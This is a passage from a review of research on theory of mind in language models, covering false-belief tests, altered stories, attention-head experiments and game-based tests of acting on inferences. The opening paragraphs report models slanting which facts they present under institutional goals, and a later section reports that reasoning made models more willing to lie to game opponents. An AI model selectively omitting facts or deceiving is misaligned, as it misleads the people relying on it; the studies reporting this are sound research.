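People also find selective truth hard to label. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI judges labeled tactics in persuasive conversations and agreed least about which statements were technically true but misleading (a kappa of 0.36). More recent models are still worse at identifying omission than fabrication. In *RCMN* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had an F1 score of 0.63 for recognizing fabricated or altered content in public statements and 0.46 for recognizing selective presentation. GPT-5.6 Sol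 scored 0.52 and 0.28. A model cannot easily detect that a fact is missing if it has only the statement and its immediate context.

Models may encounter more of this kind of writing as other models produce it. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 models a fixed set of favorable and unfavorable facts, and found that an institutional goal such as increasing adoption made them slant their selection. Requiring honesty does not necessarily prevent this. In a persuasion game in *Verification Required* (2026), disclosure rules largely stopped one model from inventing facts, but it began to reveal only favorable facts. The receiving model grew more pessimistic as the sender's credibility weakened. Some pessimism is justified there, because a sender that can withhold facts but cannot lie has probably left out unfavorable ones.

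## False-belief stories and how models solve them

Most of the evidence that language models have a theory of mind comes from false-belief stories like the one about Sally and Anne. If the same ability were needed to pass these stories and to spot a salesman's motive, a model that passed them should also be hard to mislead. The best models now pass the ordinary stories almost every time, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about what passing shows. At first they argued mainly by altering the stories until the models failed. More recently, some have examined the models' internal workings to see how they reach the answer.

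### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) started the dispute with stories like this one. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside, but she reads the label. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ____, and the correct answer is "popcorn". In the second, she phones a friend to say she has just found a bag full of ____, and the correct answer is "chocolate".

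A model could get both right by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. In a revised version of the study, Kosinski therefore added three variants of each story in which the character is right, for example because she looks into the bag or a cousin tells her what it contains. He also added a copy of each version with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model solved a story only if it completed all 16 resulting sentences correctly. Half of the 40 stories were about misleading containers and half were Sally-Anne stories. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, about when the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them.

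The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the stories, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-old children. It solved 90% of the container stories and 60% of the other stories. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, fewer than three-year-olds do.

The comparison with children is rough, because studies of children seldom use such a strict rule. If errors were random, a model that completed about 90% of the sentences correctly would solve 20% of the stories, and one that completed about 98% correctly would solve 75%. But GPT-3.5's errors were not random. Its November 2022 version solved 60% of the stories when only the false-belief variants counted, and 20% when the others counted too. It often treated Sam as mistaken when she wasn't. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%, which is the best evidence in the study that its answers depended on what Sam knew.

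### Eight small changes

Kosinski made those revisions partly in response to criticism such as Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Ullman took two stories from the first version and changed a few details so that the character should no longer be mistaken. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The table shows how likely GPT-3.5 was to give the wrong answer, first when completing sentences about what the character "believes" or "thinks", and then when completing sentences about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

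| Change to the story | "Believes" or "thinks" | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
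| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

In all eight cases, GPT-3.5 was wrong less often with the other wording. With the transparent bag, it predicted that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate, but that she is delighted to have found popcorn. An accidental double space in the prompt changed the second prediction back to chocolate, so these answers are poor evidence that the model was reasoning about Sam.

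Ullman argues that a few failures of this kind should outweigh many successes. If a machine can answer 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized a table, and nobody would average the results and call it 99% successful at multiplication. Kosinski replies that eight hand-picked examples from two stories don't show how often a model fails. He adds that a model might fail a story about a transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency, rather than because it doesn't understand minds.

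Kosinski's own controls largely settled the dispute in Ullman's favor for GPT-3.5, but not for GPT-4, which passed most of them. Kosinski seems to have been partly right about transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, by Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, examined why models fail the altered stories. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*, it found that many of the errors disappear when the story explicitly states what transparency implies, that Sam can see the popcorn.

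### People fail some of them too

Ullman assumed that people would find his changes trivial. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 757 people, who failed half of the altered versions. The models still did significantly worse than people, but people's errors make the models' failures less revealing than they first appeared.

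The wording of the story with the transparent containers may have misled some readers. Like the original, it says that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and a reader may well take that as a hint that John is mistaken, because there is no other reason to mention it. The story also doesn't say that John looks at the containers before he decides where the cat is. However, Ullman found that GPT-3.5 still failed when he added that John looks carefully around the room.

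Strachan and colleagues gave people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 ordinary false-belief stories and four other tests. People and models scored close to 100% on the false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints and a set of "strange stories" about things like misunderstandings and double bluffs.

GPT-4 did worse than people at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realizing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't say. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Llama 2 scored higher than GPT-4 on the original question, at nearly 100%, but it may not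 have made the inference. Further tests suggested that it tended to answer that the character didn't know, regardless of the story.

*ToMBench* (2024) tests theory of mind with eight kinds of task. GPT-4 outscored people on its false-belief stories but trailed them by about ten percentage points overall.

### Stories chosen to be hard

Ullman wrote his eight stories by hand. In *Explore Theory of Mind*, Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for stories that models get wrong. The program builds each story by combining events in which characters enter, leave, talk to each other and move objects. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1-70B.

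Those scores are low because the search looked for stories that models get wrong, so they don't estimate how often a model misjudges beliefs in general. They do show that many such stories exist, and that a model can get nearly every simple story right and still fail on stories where people keep coming and going.

Newer models do much better on the simple stories and on versions changed the way Ullman changed them. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models to divide probability among several containers according to where an absent character thinks an object is. GPT-5 assigned about 100% of the probability to the right container in every condition, however much reasoning it did. GPT-4o assigned 43% to it in one condition and about 77% in the others, while GPT-4o-mini never assigned it more than 35%.

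de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the principles behind Ullman's, since later models might have learned the published ones. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 coped better with the changes than other models did. The researchers think that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding an answer it could already reach, and doubt that it adds a new form of theory of mind.

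*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for reasoning. It tested models on HiToM, a set of stories with beliefs nested up to four levels deep (what Anne thinks Bob thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75%, ahead of its non-reasoning model GPT-4o at 61%, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 55%, behind its non-reasoning model V3 at 69%. More reasoning effort also seemed to lower scores, with o3 scoring 84% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest.

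Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex stories, but a simpler explanation is that the models reached the token limit before finishing their answers. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit would cut off an English text. When they stopped a small Qwen model after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%, as one would expect if many of its wrong answers had been unfinished.

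None of this shows how the models of late 2026 would do on Sclar's stories, and there seems to be no published score. It is clear, though, that the best models pass ordinary false-belief stories, and the dispute is now about how they do it.

### Right answers for different reasons

Kosinski presented the models' success as a dilemma. Either false-belief stories measure theory of mind, in which case models that pass have it, or they don't, in which case psychologists should reconsider decades of research on children. Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that people judge minds partly by what they know about how the behavior came about, so it is consistent to trust the test for children and doubt it for machines. For example, ignoring "have a nice day" is rude when a person says it but not when it is a recording.

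Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two questions. The first is whether a model that reads about an action infers the same mental state as people who observe it. The second is whether the model uses the same procedure as people to infer it. Much of the disagreement about theory of mind in models, they say, comes from researchers answering different questions. Those who credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the answers match, while those who deny it use altered stories to argue that the procedures differ, so both can be right.

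They use the example of a robot built to pass the mirror test to show that matching answers is not enough. In this test, psychologists put a red dot on an animal's or a child's forehead and see whether the subject touches its own forehead when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but nobody would conclude that the test is useless for children.

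A language model might pass a false-belief story by a similar shortcut. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers may also train a model on the examples that earlier versions failed, raising its score without changing its method. Ullman acknowledged this risk when he published his alterations, noting that he was probably "shooting future researchers in the foot".

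Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that the harder altered stories are, the more they test other things, such as memory for many characters or knowledge of physics. Putting a scene into words also changes it. A child watching a puppet show sees a plastic bag and doesn't think about its smell, but a reader told that Sam "cannot smell what is in the bag" will wonder why the writer mentions it, and may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend comparing models with people's actual answers instead of assuming that people would answer perfectly.

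How a model solves false-belief stories matters to anyone who wants to use its score to predict how it will respond to a dishonest stranger, because the fork shortcut would not help it there. Kosinski thinks that machines that behave as if they had a theory of mind would matter as much in practice as machines that have one, and he is right for tasks that resemble the stories.

### How far word patterns go

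One possible explanation is that models rely on simple patterns in language. Stories in which people look for things where they left them are common, so a model that has learned only which words tend to follow which might answer some false-belief questions correctly.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested this with 41 open-weight models, most of them fairly small. Each model was given 192 short passages in which someone moves an object, with or without the owner's knowledge. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the old and new locations as the next word. They varied which location the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last, so a model could not do well just by favoring one position.

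In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted significantly in the right direction when the owner had not seen the move. The models averaged 56% accuracy, not far above guessing, and the best reached 74.5%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's size. The 613 people who completed the same passages were right about 83% of the time.

Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics, as these models capture them, explain some but not all of people's sensitivity to what a character knows. That is fair for these models, but it doesn't set a limit on what a larger model can learn from text. GPT-5's near-perfect answers on similar stories suggest that any limit is much higher, though GPT-5 has also had a lot of training beyond predicting text.

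The study also found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was about as large as in many of the models, so it could come from how English speakers use "thinks", which often signals that somebody is wrong. GPT-3.5 showed the same bias in all four of Ullman's stories about the cat, so some of its errors there may reflect the verb rather than a failure to follow the story.

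### Swapping the outputs of attention heads

Researchers can't tell from answers alone which procedure produced them, so Sahin and colleagues looked for it inside two models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and Google's Gemma-2-27B. These models process text in a stack of layers, each containing dozens of attention heads. Each head draws information from certain earlier words into the word being processed. The Qwen model has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all.

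In one false-belief story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. A model asked where Alice would go to find the truck should answer Elm Avenue. In the matching story, Alice watches the truck move, so the correct answer is Juniper Lane.

The researchers wanted to find heads that register whether Alice's belief is out of date. The difficulty is that the right answer usually changes along with her belief, so a head that only carried the answer would look the same. They got around this by pairing stories with the same answer:

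1. In story A, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice's knowledge. She would go to Elm Avenue.
2. In story B, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. She would again go to Elm Avenue.
3. The researchers run the model on both stories and record what each head outputs at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.
4. They run story B again, but replace one head's output with the output it had in story A.

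If that head carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should now shift toward answering Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in story B. Juniper Lane is not the right answer to either story, so a head that only carried "Elm Avenue" from one story to the other could not cause this shift.

They score each head by how far the swap moves the model. A model gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, before it converts the numbers into probabilities. The score is

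score = (logit of predicted answer − logit of correct answer, with the swap) − (the same difference without the swap)

where the predicted answer is the one the model should shift to if the head carries the information in question. To find heads that carry the answer itself, the researchers used pairs in which the locations differ but Alice is equally well informed in both.

In Qwen, the attention heads that register an outdated belief are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieve the answer are in layers 36 to 46. Scores for the two roles correlate only weakly across all 1,920 heads (0.26), so these are largely different heads. The two effects also appear to be additive. When both Alice's knowledge and the answer change, the heads' scores correlate 0.98 with the sum of the two separate sets of scores, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for each set alone. Gemma showed the same pattern.

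### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

The same procedure works on things that have no mind. A photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue goes out of date when the truck moves, as Alice's belief does, and psychologists have long used such photographs as a comparison for false beliefs. The researchers also used short Python programs. The line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so a later change to `a` leaves `b` as it was, like Alice's belief after she has driven off. The line `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so the change also appears in `b`, just as Alice's belief changes if she watches the truck move.

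In Qwen, mostly the same heads respond to the mismatch for beliefs, photographs and Python lists. Their scores for beliefs correlate 0.90 with those for lists and 0.76 with those for photographs, and the scores for photographs and lists correlate 0.85. Beliefs surprisingly resemble lists more than photographs, but the Python results come from a single kind of program, so the order may not mean much.

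Two tasks could use the same heads for different signals, so Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signals are interchangeable. They measured how the outputs of 22 of these heads differ between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then pushed the outputs in that direction while the model read about Alice. This shifted its answers about 111% as much as the signal from belief stories did, and the signal from Python lists shifted them 75% as much. The transfer was weaker the other way. The belief signal had 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on lists. The tasks therefore seem to share only part of their signal.

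How the mismatch leads to the answer is less certain. The proposed mechanism is that the signal from the middle layers determines whether the later heads attend to the old location or the new one. Removing the signal from stories in which Alice is mistaken did make the later heads attend more to the truck's new location, but the model still gave the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 97% before. Adding the signal to stories in which she is well informed had more effect, changing the answer to the old location in 31% of cases. So the signal influences where the later heads attend, but the model evidently has other ways of reaching the answer.

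The researchers also point out a flaw in the stories. The text always names the outdated location first, so a head that registered "use the first place mentioned" would be hard to tell from one that registered an outdated belief. They addressed this in Python, where they could keep the position of the answer fixed, and swapping the heads' outputs still had nearly as much effect. Order of mention is therefore unlikely to explain the result for lists, but varying the order in the belief stories, as in the passages that Trott and colleagues used, would be a more direct check.

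These results count against the idea that the models merely recall how Sally-Anne stories end, since recalling a memorized story shouldn't require the same heads as processing a Python list. The models seem instead to have a general way of checking whether a record still matches the world, and to apply it to beliefs. Unlike the robot's trick, noticing that Alice's information is out of date is the correct way to solve the problem, even if the same heads have other uses.

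The models' procedure seems to differ from people's. Brain imaging suggests that the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers dispute that interpretation. If it is right, these models match people's answers using a different procedure, a possibility Hu, Sosa and Ullman raised.

The study found no components that the models use only for reasoning about minds, but that is weak evidence that none exist. A correlation of 0.76 is also compatible with some differences between how the models handle beliefs and photographs. The evidence comes from two mid-sized models and three simple story outlines, and the Python comparison of heads and the steering were done only in Qwen. Nobody knows whether a much larger model would use the same method, or whether these heads play the same role in stories as complicated as Sclar's.

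### A label that somebody wrote

Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not address how models attribute intentions or desires. The mechanism they found does not depend on either. It works for a photograph and a list, which have no intentions or desires, and it would work just as well for Alice if she hated tacos. Knowing that someone's information is out of date is useful, but it doesn't explain why that person is recommending a VPN.

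False-belief stories also put the model in an easy position. The narrator tells it that the bag contains popcorn, and it only has to work out what Sam, who can't see inside, will conclude from the label. Like Sally, Sam isn't addressing the model and wants nothing from it. Some of the harder tests include lies and bluffs, but the characters aim them at each other, not at the model.

Like Sam, who can read the bag's label but can't see inside, someone watching a sponsored video hears claims about a product she can't inspect. The person making those claims earns money if she believes them. To turn the popcorn story into a test of vigilance, a researcher would have to remove the sentence that says what is in the bag, have a shopkeeper tell the model that it is full of chocolate, and vary how much the shopkeeper earns from the sale.

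## Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

A model that has inferred what a shopkeeper knows and wants still has to use that inference when deciding whether to believe him. Psychologists call this applied theory of mind, which means using an inference about someone's mind to predict, judge or act, rather than stating it when asked. Models that do well on false-belief stories have done much worse on some tests of applied theory of mind. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but how much depends heavily on the test.

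### Moldy chips

The clearest examples come from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, who test models with stories of two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
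3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story doesn't say that Mary can't see the chips, so the model has to infer that the can is opaque. The full set has 1,147 stories about ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws and health products that a patient can't check before buying. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and the researchers kept the ones that three annotators all approved. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

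| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 8% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 98% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 96% | 84% | 60% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 99% | 59% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 99% | 64% | 40% |

Most of these models date from 2024. The newest model Gu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 from August 2025, did worse on the last two questions than o1-preview had a year earlier.

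Most of the scores for judging behavior are far below 50%, so the models were not guessing. Llama 3.1-405B called the character's choice unreasonable in 90% of the stories, as if she knew about the mold, though it said she was unaware in 98% of them. GPT-4o's written reasoning on another story shows how this can happen. In that story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that he would alert animal control, because the toolbox contained a snake and his main concern would be safety. Its reasoning did not address whether he knew about the snake.

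People answered the same questions for 50 of the stories, and their accuracy fell much less from one question to the next. The researchers also tried other wordings of the question about reasonableness on three of the models, and none scored above 30%.

The test has a weakness that Kosinski's revised false-belief stories avoided. Every character in *SimpleToM* is unaware of the problem, so the right answers are always "not aware", the uninformed action and "reasonable". A model could get a perfect score on the first question by always answering "not aware". A habit like this may explain why Meta's Llama 3.2-1B scored 92% on that question while the larger Llama 3.2-3B scored 62%. A model that answered "not reasonable" whenever a story mentioned mold or snakes would also score very low on the third question. Stories in which Mary has looked inside the can would show whether a model's answers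 depend on what she knows.

### Reminders and worked examples

Gu and colleagues then gave three models various kinds of help. The table lists the models' accuracy first at predicting behavior and then at judging it.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 15% | 58% / 10% | 67% / 25% |
| Think step by step | 63% / 39% | 57% / 35% | 77% / 39% |
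| The model's own answer about awareness | 83% / 42% | 90% / 26% | 97% / 84% |
| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87% / 87% | 88% / 80% | 93% / 78% |
| Both of the previous two | 94% / 95% | 95% / 91% | 97% / 97% |

A general instruction to reason helped only somewhat, but directing the models to consider what people were aware of nearly closed the gap. The models could evidently make the inference and use it, but often didn't do so unprompted.

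In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open-weight models to find out whether models are unable to apply what they infer or are able to but don't. A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behavior from 29% to 63%, and briefly training the model on an answered example as well raised it to 70%. Putting an answered example in the prompt instead raised it to 66% but lowered accuracy at judging behavior from 26% to 14%. So at least some of the failure can be corrected, though help with one question can reduce accuracy on another. Because the right answers in *SimpleToM* never vary, an example may also teach a model which kind of answer to give without improving its reasoning about people.

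Scores on this test also depend a lot on the method. Saxena and colleagues report an average of 69% for Qwen2.5-7B across the three questions, while Gu and colleagues report 42%. One possible reason is that Saxena and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers instead of having it write one. They also found much smaller gaps on two other theory-of-mind tests, and on one of these Qwen did better at the applied questions. But those tests compare quite different kinds of questions, whereas the three questions about Mary all depend on the same fact.

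### Predicting Rock without playing Paper

Even the question about what Mary will do tests only prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because they do not test whether a model uses its predictions. We assume that people who can predict what somebody will do also use the prediction in deciding what to do themselves. This assumption makes question-and-answer tests informative about people, but it may not hold for a model. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. By their definitions, predicting that Mary will pay is literal, though Gu and colleagues count it as applied.

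They illustrate the problem with Rock, Paper, Scissors. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The model plays 100 rounds against a partner who makes the same move every time, for example always Rock. After a few rounds, it should play Paper and keep winning. The researchers measure how far it falls short of the best possible play, which they call regret:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points the model earned) / number of rounds

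A model that chose its moves at random would average 0 points per round against this partner, while always playing Paper would earn 1, so the random model's regret would be 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
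|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move almost perfectly and played about as well as a random player.

An even mix of the three moves is the standard game-theoretic solution because no opponent can exploit it, so the models could be defended as cautious. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy guards against the worst possible opponent, and makes little sense to keep using against someone who has played Rock dozens of times in a row.

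A more serious objection is that these predictions required very little theory of mind. The model had to continue a written record of a game in which the partner had made the same move every round, so a program that repeated the last entry would do well. When the researchers asked Mixtral to predict the move in an ordinary question, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%, and when it reasoned step by step, accuracy fell to 34%, which is chance level. Some of the gap in the table therefore reflects the difference between continuing a pattern and making a decision, rather than a failure to act on an understanding of the partner.

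To avoid this objection, the researchers ran another experiment in which they told Llama 3 70B which move its partner was about to make, so it didn't have to predict anything. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the learning program, which had to discover the partner's habit. When they also told the model to maximize its reward, its regret fell to 0.15. The model seems to have had trouble working out the winning response from the payoffs.

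These are old models, and a small reasoning model in the same study did much better. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a regret of 0.07 against the repetitive partner, slightly better than the learning program, although it predicted only 64% of the partner's moves correctly. It played better than it could have by relying on its stated predictions. This supports the researchers' claim that neither ability implies the other, but it is evidence against the idea that models generally predict better than they act. The same model did badly against a partner who responded to its previous moves, with a regret of 0.91.

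### Opponents who adapt

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used opponents that form expectations about the player, unlike a partner who always plays Rock. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee wants to work when there is an inspection and shirk when there isn't. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that tracked their choices and anticipated their reactions.

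The researchers' formula for the value of working implies that a correct match earned 50 cents and a mismatch earned nothing, though people earned points instead of cents. A player who chose by flipping a coin would therefore average 25 cents per round, whatever the employer did.

| Player | Average per round | Average when told to predict the employer's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
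| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, but neither did much better than a coin flip. The older models did far worse than a coin flip. DeepSeek worked in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, so the employer could easily learn to inspect them.

Telling the older models to predict first greatly increased their earnings, which Sohail and colleagues attribute to better reasoning about what the opponent would do. That explanation fits GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance, and both models still earned much more than before. The instruction probably helped those two mainly because they no longer shirked nearly every time.

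### Inferring depth of reasoning from choices

Two players can earn the same amount while reasoning differently about the employer, so the researchers compared each player's choices with several rules for playing the game. The simplest rule ignores the employer and repeats whatever has paid off. A more sophisticated one estimates how likely the employer is to skip the inspection, based on what the employer has done before. The deepest rule also allows for the employer's watching the employee:

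new estimate = old estimate + η × (employer's choice − old estimate) + κ × (employee's choice − what the employer expected)

The estimate is the probability that the employer does not inspect. The employer's choice is 1 for no inspection and 0 for an inspection, and the employee's choice is 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The numbers η and κ set how strongly each part affects the estimate.

Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. The employer thought there was a 20% chance that the employee would work, and didn't inspect. If the employee shirked, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.63. If she worked, it is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.73, because an employer who has just seen her work will be less likely to inspect. A player who tracked only the employer's choices would have κ = 0 and arrive at 0.65 in both cases. The two kinds of player therefore make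 different choices over many rounds, so researchers can tell from a player's choices which rule fits.

For each rule, the researchers found the values of η, κ and a measure of randomness that made the player's choices most probable. They then estimated how well the rule would predict choices it had not been fitted to. The deepest rule did best for people and for GPT-5. The simplest rule at first fitted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek best. When the two models were told to predict the employer, the deepest rule fitted GPT-4.1 best, and the rule that tracks only the employer's choices fitted DeepSeek best.

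The best-fitting rules can still describe a player badly, so the researchers also simulated games with those rules. For DeepSeek without the prediction step, the simplest rule fit best, but none of the rules fit well. The simulated player chose to work in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek almost never did. The deepest rule reproduced people's behavior well. For GPT-5, it matched the earnings and amount of work but underestimated how often the model switched between working and shirking. Even where a rule fits well, GPT-5 may be making the same choices by some other calculation.

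The researchers tested adaptation more directly in Rock, Paper, Scissors, against opponents with three fixed depths of reasoning. A level-0 opponent follows its own past habits. A level-1 opponent assumes the player is at level 0 and tries to beat him, and a level-2 opponent assumes the player is at level 1. The best response is always to reason exactly one level deeper than the opponent. Reasoning deeper than that doesn't help, because the player would be countering a strategy the opponent isn't using.

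GPT-5 earned more than people against all three opponents. It did better against the more sophisticated ones, while people did slightly worse. A fitted model of how players estimate an opponent's level suggests this is because GPT-5 usually played one level above each opponent, while people clearly did so only against level 0. DeepSeek's scores fell steeply as opponents became more sophisticated, and predicting first made the decline less steep but didn't raise its overall score.

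The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, because the models saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. The analysis of levels also left out the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model showed no dominant belief about the opponent. Players who chose the right level more often did not reliably earn more. Still, GPT-5 clearly used its opponents' behavior to choose its own moves, which Riemer and colleagues found earlier models failed to do.

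### Ask, tell or pass

A player often has to work out what someone knows from what that person could have seen. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models on a team game that requires this. In one scenario, the player's teammate, B, puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room. While B is away, an opponent moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. B will then have to say what is in the bag, and a correct answer earns the team a point. Telling B what is in the bag or asking someone a question loses half a point, while passing loses nothing. The player should tell B about the ball here, but should pass if B watched the switch.

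Ackerman paid particular attention to how models chose an action without writing out their reasoning. Under that condition, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched the ten human players at judging what others knew, but none did clearly better than chance at recognizing when they lacked information themselves. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at everything tested. Reasoning also made models more willing to lie to opponents, though the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors.

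To find out why the models failed without reasoning, Ackerman asked some of the more successful ones about the scenarios directly. 99.7% of the time, they correctly reported what a teammate with a false belief thought was in the container. But when they had to decide whether to correct a teammate who might be mistaken, they acted correctly only 64% of the time. When Ackerman replaced the scenario with a list of what each player knew or believed, that figure rose to 97%. So the models understood the rules and could act on a belief once it was written down.

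The contrast between 99.7% and 64% exaggerates the gap, however, because the direct question covered only teammates with false beliefs, while many of the mistakes in the game involved teammates who were right. Without reasoning, models tended to tell the teammate the answer whether or not he needed it, which may have as much to do with habit as with theory of mind. Deciding what to say to change someone's mind would require more than this game does.

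The models fail differently in scenarios that test self-knowledge. In these, the player leaves the room while others stay behind, so the contents of a container may have changed. The player should ask a teammate, but the models asked or correctly passed only 53% of the time. When asked directly about their own knowledge, they were right only 62% of the time, so most of their failures here came from not recognizing that their information might be out of date. This could matter for vigilance, because a reader who doesn't notice that she is missing information has no reason to look for it.

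### A possible link to discounting

GPT-5's results suggest that the gap is not a single general weakness. The model adapted to opponents in Rock, Paper, Scissors better than people did, yet it judged 60% of the choices in *SimpleToM* unreasonable. A plausible explanation is that playing a game obviously requires thinking about the opponent's next move, while a question about whether Mary's purchase was reasonable doesn't prompt the model to consider what she knew. The large effect of reminders fits this explanation. There seem to be no published *SimpleToM* scores for the models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still need the reminder.

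The same thing might happen when models detect a problem with a source but don't discount what it says. Reminders also affected the results in the experiments on medical spin and sponsored videos. In each case, a model may have been able to draw the relevant conclusion but didn't draw it, or didn't use it, until it was reminded.

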